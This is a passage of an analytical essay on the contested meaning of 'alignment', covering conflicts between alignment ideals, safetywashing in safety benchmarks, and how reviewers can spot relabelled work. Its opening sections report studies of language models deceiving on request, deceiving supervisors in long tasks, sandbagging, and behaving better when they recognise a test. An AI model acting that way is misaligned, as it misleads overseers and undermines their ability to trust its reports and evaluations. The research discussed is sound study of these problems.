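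More capable models are better at deceiving. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies, while a version of GPT-3 failed even in simple scenarios. In Hoodwinked, a game in which one player is secretly a killer, GPT-4 got away with killing more often than smaller models did. Training models to follow instructions seems to have a similar effect. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) found that two Llama models trained to follow instructions were better at deceiving on request than the versions without that training. InstructGPT was likewise better than GPT-3 at writing abuse on request. So work on Task Reliability can add an ability that a misaligned system could use, although these models were doing as they were told.

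The evidence on how often models deceive is mixed. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates accuracy, whether a model's beliefs are true, from honesty, whether its statements match those beliefs under pressure to lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). This fits the concern that making models more competent doesn't make them behave better. It doesn't show how fixing hallucinations would affect honesty, because models trained with more computation also differ in many other ways.

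*LH-Deception* (2025) offers evidence for the opposite. In this simulation, models worked through 14 tasks for a supervisor who decided when each was finished. Models that needed more attempts deceived the supervisor more often (a correlation of 0.72). The researchers suggest that weaker models are more likely to deceive when they can't meet the supervisor's requirements. If so, greater competence would remove one reason to deceive. But a supervisor may also send work back because it looks deceptive, in which case the deception would cause the extra attempts.

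*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) notes that stronger models tend to have more situational awareness and that this awareness could make sandbagging possible. These points are a reason to study the link between the two, but they don't measure it.

A clearer conflict is between Task Reliability and Social Judiciousness. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community Is Unintentionally Building A Censor's Toolkit* that methods for preventing harmful output also serve censorship and manipulation. Here the conflict depends on who uses the methods. Developers can train a chatbot not to explain how to make a bomb, and a government could use the same training to stop it from discussing a protest. If that training works, the chatbot does what its developers intend, and its users are worse informed.

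The ideals therefore sometimes conflict, but Jha and colleagues haven't shown that this is typical, and hallucination is one of their weaker examples.

### The case for a broad term

Jha and colleagues find it implausible that a single ideal of alignment could cover all these concerns. They argue that if a change brings a system closer to one ideal and further from another, no single ideal can unite the two. They compare such ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which can't both describe the same object.

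That comparison is too strong. A drug may help the heart and damage the liver, but doctors still find the concept of health useful, and a patient can have both a healthy heart and a healthy liver. Similarly, one AI system could do its tasks well, cause no social harm and never attempt a takeover, even if some changes improve one of these and worsen another. Because of these trade-offs, anyone who reports making a model "more aligned" should say in which respect, and whether it got worse in any other.

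They also reject the view that researchers disagree only about values. They argue that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who prefer other ideals must find one implausible, which is a disagreement about facts. Facts and values both matter here, but this argument leaves out people's views about what research can achieve. A researcher could consider a takeover quite likely and still work on biased medical software, perhaps because she thinks nobody knows how to prevent one.

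A more modest objection is that the ideals usually support each other. Jha and colleagues accept that some projects serve several ideals at once. For example, filtering dangerous material out of training data may reduce both social harm and the risk of takeover, with little loss of useful abilities. They reply that even outside evaluations, which also serve several ideals, may test for the wrong thing, and that anyone who believes the ideals broadly agree should argue for it. They say they have found no such argument in the published literature.

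Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) offer at least partial support for the wider meaning in *What Is AI Safety?*, a paper about the neighbouring term "AI safety". They propose that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, whatever their size. They point out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. Many catastrophic risks are also larger versions of familiar ones. For instance, AI could permanently deprive people of political power by undermining the democratic processes that misinformation already distorts.

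Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a narrow definition can exclude good work. Two papers might report similar experiments on an existing model, and only the one that mentions future catastrophes would count as safety research. A narrow definition can also suit companies, which could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules on present harms. They answer the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophic risk by arguing that such work would still get priority if it deserved it, but no longer automatically.

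This reply assumes that people who adopt the broad definition will also judge projects on their merits. A funder could adopt it and still fund whatever is easiest to measure, which would tend to favour work on existing systems. A fair comparison would consider how people would actually use the broad and narrow definitions, and nobody has made one.

Their argument also applies only partly to "alignment". They object to a field that deals only with catastrophes, but the original technical sense of alignment refers to a cause, a system pursuing the wrong goal, and the result can be as minor as dust on a carpet. One could accept a broad field of AI safety and still use "alignment" for one problem within it.

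Roytburg and Miller want to go further and unite safety and ethics research in one discipline of alignment. In their view, a system can't be safe if it treats people unjustly, or just if it is unreliable or beyond control. They recommend joint conference tracks with mixed review panels, and shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating different groups fairly. They also suggest that each field could use the other's tools. Ethicists could examine a model's internal workings to audit it for bias, and safety researchers could use participatory design to find out which values people want a system to follow.

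Jha and colleagues call these proposals premature and recommend separate reviewer pools for different kinds of alignment, partly because the co-authorship study found evidence of separate communities. They rightly say that co-authorship can't show whether two ideals conflict, but a shared benchmark could help to test this. If a change made a model more resistant to attack but less fair, researchers would have measured a trade-off of the kind Jha and colleagues describe. If the change improved both scores, they would have evidence that the ideals support each other.

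The proposed benchmark would still miss the original problem. A model could resist every attack and treat all groups equally while pursuing a goal that nobody intended, as long as that goal didn't affect its answers in the test. If researchers called such a benchmark a test of "alignment", readers could easily take a good score to mean that the model had the right goals.

Another argument for a broad term is that the choice of values affects the technical work. Grietzer and Jha (2024), in *The Problem with the Word "Alignment"*, an essay that preceded the ICML paper, criticise the assumption that engineers can find a general method for instilling goals and leave the choice of goals to others. Some values may be easy to instil with one training method and almost impossible with another. Gabriel made a similar point about rights, which are hard to express as a reward. Engineers and philosophers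 therefore have a good reason to work together, but they don't need one word for both jobs. Somebody has to distinguish the jobs to discover that a particular method can't instil a particular value.

Grietzer and Jha oppose the broad term. They list six problems that people call "the alignment problem", from avoiding a takeover to making AI's reasoning intelligible, and argue that the single name encourages people to treat one of them as the key to all the rest. A reader replied that broad labels are useful. Someone who says "I study ethics" may work on organ donation or on whether moral claims can be true, but you still learn something from the label. The comparison works well for the name of a field, but less well when a company describes a particular model as "aligned", because buyers and regulators then need to know what the company has checked.

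The wider use may even have drawn attention to the original problem. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger recalls that most AI researchers used to doubt the problem was real, or thought it silly to talk about AI systems having goals. They then saw from GPT-3's unused abilities that making a model able to do something was different from getting it to do it, and the problem very quickly became central to the field. RLHF may have blurred the meaning of "alignment", but it also gave many more people a reason to think about alignment.

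### An aligned system and a trustworthy one

Krueger nevertheless calls "alignment" a dangerous word, because it encourages people to confuse several things:

- whether an AI system is aligned, and whether anyone can show that it is
- whether it is aligned at all, and how aligned it is
- making a tool behave as intended, and making an independent agent understand people's values well enough to be trusted with power
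- methods that work on current systems, and methods that will work on superintelligence
- solving the technical problem, and preventing catastrophes from AI

Krueger's assurance problem is the problem of showing that a system is aligned. It is hard because developers train goals into AI systems by trial and error and can't simply inspect a system afterwards to see what its goals are. Krueger writes that when a company calls its model aligned, it really means that the model seems aligned to the company.

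If a model passes all of 1,000 tests for deception, and the tests are a fair sample of ordinary use, developers can be 95% confident that it deceives people in less than about 0.3% of conversations. That could still mean 30,000 deceptions in ten million conversations, so "aligned" is not a useful description without a number. And if the model can recognise a test and behaves better during one, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Developers may have given the model the right goals but be unable to prove it convincingly, or they may have failed without knowing.

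The distinction between tools and agents matters because companies are giving AI systems more independence. An agent that guesses what its user would want next, and does it, needs a much better grasp of that person's values than a translation app, which only has to translate what its user asks. Krueger expects companies to put AI in charge of building its successors, which could work so differently that today's methods for aligning and checking AI no longer apply.

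Even perfect success at instilling goals might not be enough, since people still have to decide whose intentions an AI system serves. Systems could be aligned with companies that care mainly about profit, or with a small group planning a coup. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* takes a similar position, citing an argument that individually safe AI systems can undermine social institutions when enough people use them.

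Krueger thinks all five confusions make the situation seem better than it is. However, the wider use of the term didn't cause all of them. Someone who uses "alignment" only in its original technical sense can still confuse a system that has the right goals with one that has passed some tests, or assume that today's methods will work on superintelligence. Equating alignment with the prevention of catastrophe goes back at least to Yudkowsky's definition, which covered everything needed for good outcomes. Later usage has mostly encouraged the confusion between tools and agents, since it lets a developer call a model aligned because it follows instructions.

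### Three possible harms

If the wider use of "alignment" does harm, it could do so by confusing arguments, misdirecting money and reviewers' time, or falsely reassuring policymakers.

There is some evidence of confused arguments, even among people who know the field well. Christiano, who complained that the broadest definitions exclude almost nothing, spent part of his exchange with Dai establishing what the word had meant. A reader commenting on Grietzer and Jha's essay denied that people commonly use "alignment" for avoiding an AI takeover, which the essay treats as one of the word's standard meanings.

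The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers indirect evidence about AI experts more generally. Field emailed 1,090 people who worked or studied in AI and received 111 responses. A third of respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. This idea is central to the argument that a system with the wrong goal could be dangerous, so the word "alignment" may have spread further than the reasoning behind it. But Field deliberately chose terms of increasing difficulty, which explains some of the gap.

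Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Part of it may come from the safety researchers, about 9% of respondents, who tend to know such terms and worry about the risks. The survey also had no question about what respondents thought "alignment" meant, so it can't show whether different meanings led them to different conclusions.

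One part of the survey came close to testing this. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four texts, including an excerpt from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine". If people had been sceptical because they misunderstood the problem, Russell's explanation might have changed their minds, but none of the texts had a clear effect. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, so it could have missed a small or moderate effect.

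The evidence that the term misdirects money or reviewing is weaker. Smart and colleagues quote a critic who says that, because of financial incentives, alignment work "often turns into product development in disguise". Grietzer and Jha report that some researchers concerned with AI risk similarly regard work on Task Reliability as ordinary capabilities research with a safety label. These are opinions about where the money goes. To show that the label misdirects it, a study would have to sample grants for "alignment", judge which problem each one addresses, and estimate what the funder would otherwise have supported.

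Very different papers share a label in the AAAI track, and a specialist in RLHF may be a poor judge of a system for diagnosing melanoma. Separate reviewer pools would help, but nobody has compared the quality of reviews in mixed and separate pools. Reviewers in narrow pools could also reject good work that falls between pools, which is the danger that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe.

False reassurance would do the most to hide the original problem, because a policymaker who thinks companies have solved it has little reason to ask about it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains how this could happen. Safety engineering separates requirements for what a system should achieve from requirements for what it must not do to people. A driverless taxi might have to reach its destination within 20 minutes and also avoid hitting anyone, and it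 could do the first without the second. The paper classes value alignment with requirements for what a system should achieve. It argues that developers who treat alignment as safety end up "equating safety measures with a system meeting its intent".

Policymakers could plausibly be misled in this way, but documented cases are hard to find. Roytburg and Miller argue that each research community gives policymakers an incomplete picture of alignment. They say the International AI Safety Report concentrates on technical control and existential risk and largely neglects bias and fairness. But in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger cites the same report's index as evidence that "AI safety" now covers a wider set of concerns. The AI Act, whose vagueness about audits worries Jha and colleagues, lists alignment with human intent separately from bias.

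Krueger's account of "AI safety" suggests that a broad term can also lead politicians to dismiss a problem. Researchers widened that term to include work on racial and gender bias. According to Krueger, the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry later associated "AI safety" with "wokeness", and used that association to dismiss concerns about unemployment, autonomous weapons and human extinction. He isn't sure how well this worked, though it did lead some people to speak of "AI security" instead. Something similar could happen to "alignment", but this example concerns a different word. To show that "alignment" had misled policymakers, a researcher would need to find a decision in which officials took the fact that a model followed instructions or met a standard as evidence that it had the right goals.

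## How a reviewer can tell a contribution from a change of label

Reviewers could correct some misleading uses of "alignment" before any policymaker reads them. A reviewer usually can't find out why an author chose the word, but can check whether the paper's claims depend on it. Five questions would help:

1. What does the paper try to align, and with what?
2. Does any claim change if "security", "transparency" or "compliance" replaces "alignment"?
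3. Which failure would the work prevent?
4. What result would show that it doesn't work?
5. Does the paper engage with earlier work on that failure?

This report introduces the combination, which is untested, though most of its parts come from other people's work. Jha and colleagues want authors to name what they are aligning and the alignment target, and Kirk and colleagues want them to say who defined the target. These answers should also stay the same throughout a paper. A paper changes the subject if its introduction is about how an AI system behaves and its results are about a company's records.

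A reviewer can test for relabelling by replacing "alignment" with another term, such as "transparency", and checking whether the sentence is still true. "Our ledger improves AI alignment by making every decision auditable" is just as true with "transparency" in place of "alignment", and clearer. But "Subtracting a point for each gram the cleaning robot drops makes it better aligned" becomes false if "more transparent" replaces "better aligned", because the new rule doesn't make anything easier to see.

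The substitution can mislead when the new word describes the alignment target. "Compliance" fits in a paper about training a model to obey the law, but that paper is still about an AI system's behaviour. The reviewer has to check whether the paper is about compliance by the model or by the company that runs it.

Trying the substitution before looking at the authors' names also helps. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) observes that people often treat work by safety teams or famous safety researchers as safety research by default. It says that some of this work is only "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like ordinary work on making AI more capable. The paper mentions the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names.

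Naming the failure matters because different causes need different remedies. Jha and colleagues distinguish harms caused by unrepresentative training data from harms caused by people who misuse AI. Training on more varied photographs might correct a biased face recognition system, but it would also make the system more useful to a police force that wants to track protesters.

Authors should then be able to describe a result that would count against them. For the ledger, that result might be that auditors who use it find no more faults than auditors who use an ordinary log. A survey or a philosophical argument may have no such result and still be good, but its authors can't claim to have made any system more aligned.

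Citations are the easiest part of a paper to fake, so it is more useful for a reviewer to check whether the paper draws on earlier work on the same failure, under any name. Shapiro and Shachter had almost no literature on "value alignment" to cite in 2002, but they started from the principal-agent problem, which was the relevant earlier work.

### When a safety score measures ability

Many papers cite a score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, as evidence that their method works. But a model may score higher on a safety benchmark just because it is more capable. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when people present such gains as progress on safety, and they measured how many benchmarks make this possible.

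They took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most:

capability score = w₁ × (score on test 1) + … + w₁₂ × (score on test 12)

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so a single score for each model captured about 71% of the variation across all 12 tests. Among the listed models, the score ranges from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mixtral model.

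Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. For n models without ties, it is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here is an invented example with five models and two safety tests.

| Model | Rank by capability | Rank on test X | Rank on test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
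| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The squared differences add up to 2 for test X, which gives a correlation of 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and to 18 for test Y, which gives 0.1. Someone who knew only how capable the models were could predict the results of test X quite well, but not those of test Y.

Ren and colleagues found that tests of general ability correlate with each other at about 0.68 on average. If a safety benchmark correlates with capability about as strongly, it isn't clearly measuring anything besides capability. They called correlations below 0.4 low. The table gives some of their results, with each benchmark scored so that a higher number means a safer model.

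| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Whether people prefer the model's answers (Chatbot Arena) | 0.62 |
| Quality of answers in a conversation (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Recognising what is morally acceptable (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous (BBQ) | −0.37 |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
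| Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. Training compute, estimated from a model's size and the amount of training text, gave similar results (0.80 for MT-Bench, for example).

The individual correlations are uncertain. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8, and the real uncertainty is larger because several of the models come from the same family. The correlations also describe models from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend checking benchmarks again as training methods change.

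Ren and colleagues go too far in concluding that "alignment theory" is a counterproductive guide to safety research. Their two alignment benchmarks, Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, test whether a chatbot gives answers that people like, which is the sense of "alignment" that spread with RLHF. The results can't show whether more capable systems are more likely to pursue the right goals, and they accept that current alignment benchmarks would miss dangerous edge cases that persist as models improve. More capable models were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so at least one failure that alignment researchers worry about got worse.

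### A warning, not a refutation

A high correlation doesn't show that a particular paper has made no progress on safety. Ren and colleagues' best example is calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. If a model always states the same confidence, the score has two parts:

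Brier score = (confidence − share right)² + share right × (1 − share right)

The first part is calibration error. The second depends only on how often the model is right.

| | Confidence | Share right | Calibration error | Second part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, overconfident | 90% | 60% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Weak model, corrected | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Strong model, overconfident | 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

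The strong model has a better Brier score than the corrected weak model, even though only the weak one is perfectly calibrated. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and good Brier scores across language models, so a company could release a more accurate model and misleadingly advertise its better score as better calibration. The score is informative when a researcher corrects the weak model's overconfidence, because the whole improvement, from 0.33 to 0.24, is in calibration.

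A reviewer who sees a high correlation should therefore check what the authors compared. If they applied their method to a fixed model and its general abilities hardly changed, the gain is probably real. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, and prefer measures that exclude accuracy by design, such as calibration error alone. As an example of how weak these norms are, they cite a version of the BBQ bias test that has questions with clear answers. Its designers included it to check reading comprehension, but Ren and colleagues say developers including Google DeepMind have still reported it as a safety result.

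A safety property can matter and still improve as models become more capable. In that case, the correlation is a reason for researchers to work on something else, because larger models will probably fix the problem anyway. A low correlation with capability doesn't guarantee that a test is good, since a test marked by tossing a coin would also have a correlation near zero.

Later work has raised a separate doubt about what safety benchmarks measure. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) examines tests in which the same request may be safe with one picture and dangerous with another. The researchers used two methods to label whether a model had flagged a danger, and predicted that the labels would match in at least 75% of scenes. The labels matched in 60% of scenes in one case and 44% in the other. Even a benchmark unrelated to capability may therefore give different results depending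 on how researchers label the answers.

The word "safetywashing" has also begun to spread. Roytburg and Miller apply it to the use of benchmarks as stand-ins for moral standards, which is a different practice from passing off capability as safety.

### Four papers under review

The table applies three of the questions to four works: two from blockchain research, one on legal rules, and the best-known paper on training language models with human feedback.

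| Work | What it aligns, and with what | Failure it would prevent | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Blockchain the Future of AI Alignment?* | AI systems in general, with human values and ethical principles | Altered data, and decisions that nobody can check | Auditors find no more faults with a blockchain than with an ordinary log |
| Neulinger's proof-of-personhood proposal | The rules for AI, with the votes of verified humans | AI agents voting on the rules that bind them | Agents get past the identity check |
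| Hu, Jing and colleagues' legal training | A model's verdicts on stories, with two EU laws | An AI system's illegal conduct going unnoticed | Training doesn't improve verdicts on new cases |
| InstructGPT | A model's answers, with contractors' preferences | Unhelpful, false or toxic answers | Contractors like GPT-3's answers just as much |

The blockchain review concludes that the technology contributes to alignment mainly through transparency, immutability and decentralised control, which make AI decisions easier to audit. Replacing "alignment" with "transparency" would not change that conclusion. Many of the uses the review describes protect the data that goes into AI systems, such as medical records, student files and refugees' biometric details.

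Replacing "alignment" with "transparency" would change the meaning of a few passages in the review. It mentions a proposal to deny resources to AI agents that break agreed values, and another to reward agents with tokens for serving human interests. Both are about how AI agents behave, which "transparency" wouldn't describe.

The review compares itself with five earlier reviews, on blockchain security, blockchain ethics, converging technologies, AI ethics and safety assurance, none of which reviews alignment research. It suggests measures for future studies, such as bias detection rates and transparency indices, but a system could do well on both and still pursue the wrong goal. A fair reviewer could accept most of the article under a title such as "Blockchain and accountable AI", but should ask for evidence or a correction where the abstract claims to have demonstrated greater robustness.

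"Security" describes the personhood proposal well, because its main claim is that AI agents can't take part in the vote. But the failure it tries to prevent, AI agents voting, is specific to AI, unlike a forged entry in a supply chain. An agent that would gain from looser rules has a reason to vote for them, much as Soares and Fallenstein expected capable systems to resist correction. The proposal protects the choice of an alignment target but leaves open how to make a system pursue it. "Alignment" is a defensible label if the abstract makes this limit clear.

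It would also be easy to test. A conference could ask for a trial in which attackers try to register 1,000 people who don't exist. If 50 of these fake voters get a vote, they could decide any contest with a margin smaller than 50. The most relevant earlier work is on Sybil attacks and identity checks, which a security specialist is more likely to know than an alignment researcher is.

**Training on legal rules.** Hu, Jing and colleagues already call their subject "compliance", so replacing "alignment" with that word changes little. Their tests on cases held back from training make the paper a contribution on legal judgement under either name, although the doubts about the labels remain.

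The reviewer should object only if the authors also claim that the trained model is aligned with the law. To support that claim, they would have to test whether the model itself obeys the law, for instance in a purchasing task where breaking it saves money.

None of the three substitute words fits the InstructGPT paper, but "helpfulness" does. Replacing "alignment" with "helpfulness" would leave the main result the same, that contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. The paper's criticism of GPT-3's training objective would change, because it is about the technical problem that "alignment" originally referred to.

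Size can't explain why contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, because it started from GPT-3 and has the same number of parameters. The correlations therefore don't count against InstructGPT, even though tests of human preference tend to reward capability. The comparison is like the one between the weak model's two Brier scores. Ouyang and colleagues also built on earlier work on RLHF. A reviewer should accept the paper and ask for an abstract that doesn't treat every unhelpful answer as misalignment. The reviewer would make much the same request of the blockchain review, although that paper needs larger changes.

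### How well reviewers agree

Two careful reviewers could still answer the five questions differently. Nobody appears to have measured how often reviewers agree that a paper is relabelled, but there is some evidence on whether they agree about which safety research is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether AI models can judge research proposals as experienced safety researchers do.

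An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

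Baig and colleagues then kept only clear cases, in which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time on these 92 pairs. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. A conference reviewer has to judge unclear cases too, so the 53% may be the better guide to ordinary reviewing.

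In recordings of the discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Simple questions about what a paper aligns and what came before it might prevent some of these. But a checklist of such questions won't settle the 23% that came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would carry over to new situations, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes research valuable.

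AI reviewers don't yet solve this problem. On 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. The other models were close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The sample is too small to rank the models reliably.

Each proposal that Fable 5 compared answered a question about AI safety. When the two proposals in a pair answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the experts 69% of the time. Its overall score was 60%, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, the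 models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. An AI reviewer that is given a call for papers might similarly favour a paper that repeats the call's vocabulary, though nobody has tested this.

A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had much chance to do well. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models apparently couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more time and information. The benchmark also measures which proposals researchers prefer, and a reviewer can dislike a paper while agreeing that its label is accurate.

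### Two kinds of mistake

A reviewer can wrongly accept relabelled work or wrongly exclude a newcomer with something to contribute. Stricter reviewing makes the first mistake less common and the second more common. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones, shows a similar trade-off. With standard instructions, an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, caught 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered weak and passed all the good ones. With harsher instructions, it caught 55.6% of the weak proposals but passed only 74.4% of the good ones.

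Suppose a lenient reviewer and a strict one are equally good at spotting relabelled papers, and an alignment track receives 100 papers, of which 20 are relabelled. The lenient reviewer catches one of the 20 and rejects no genuine papers. The strict reviewer catches 11 but also rejects about 20 of the 80 genuine papers. Strictness would be worthwhile only if accepting a relabelled paper did at least about twice as much harm as rejecting a genuine one.

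For most papers, accepting relabelled work seems less harmful than rejecting a real contribution. A melanoma study in an alignment track takes up a place and some reviewers' time, but doctors can still use its results. If reviewers reject a paper by an economist who has worked on delegation for twenty years because it cites the wrong people, the field could lose a useful idea. Reviewers should be stricter when a company or regulator may rely on relabelled work, since it can then do more harm, for example when a certifier calls a product "aligned" because its logs are complete.

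Reviewers can reduce the harm from both mistakes by asking for a new label before they consider rejection. A wrong label doesn't make an experiment worse, so a sound paper with the wrong title needs a new one, and perhaps a different track. If the reviewer is wrong about the label, the author has at most a term to change and can defend it in a reply.

### Separate pools and mixed panels

Jha and colleagues want large conferences to divide alignment into subareas, each with its own reviewers. Baig and colleagues similarly recommend organising future ratings around people's narrower specialisms. Specialists are more likely to know the earlier work and to have realistic expectations of a technique. Jha and colleagues add that their three ideals aren't the only possible ones and shouldn't be treated as fixed.

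Reviewers from the same field are more likely to use a term the same way. Blockchain researchers may see nothing odd in calling a voting system "alignment", and RLHF researchers may call any answer that raters like "aligned". Roytburg and Miller's mixed panels would include someone who finds the usage strange and asks what it means.

It is less clear that a mixed panel would agree. In TASTE, discussion didn't bring researchers closer overall to colleagues outside their pair. Agreement with those colleagues was 53% before the discussions and 49% after. Among strongly confident judgements it rose from 59% to 68%, but that could be chance, because there were only about 70 comparisons at each stage. All ten researchers worked on AI safety, and a panel that included ethicists or lawyers might have more to disagree about.

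A conference could divide the questions between two reviewers so that they don't need to agree. A specialist in the paper's method would judge the earlier work and say what result would count against its claims. A reviewer from another field would try the substitution without seeing the authors' names, then write one sentence on what the authors align and with what. If the authors don't recognise their work in that sentence, they should rewrite the abstract.
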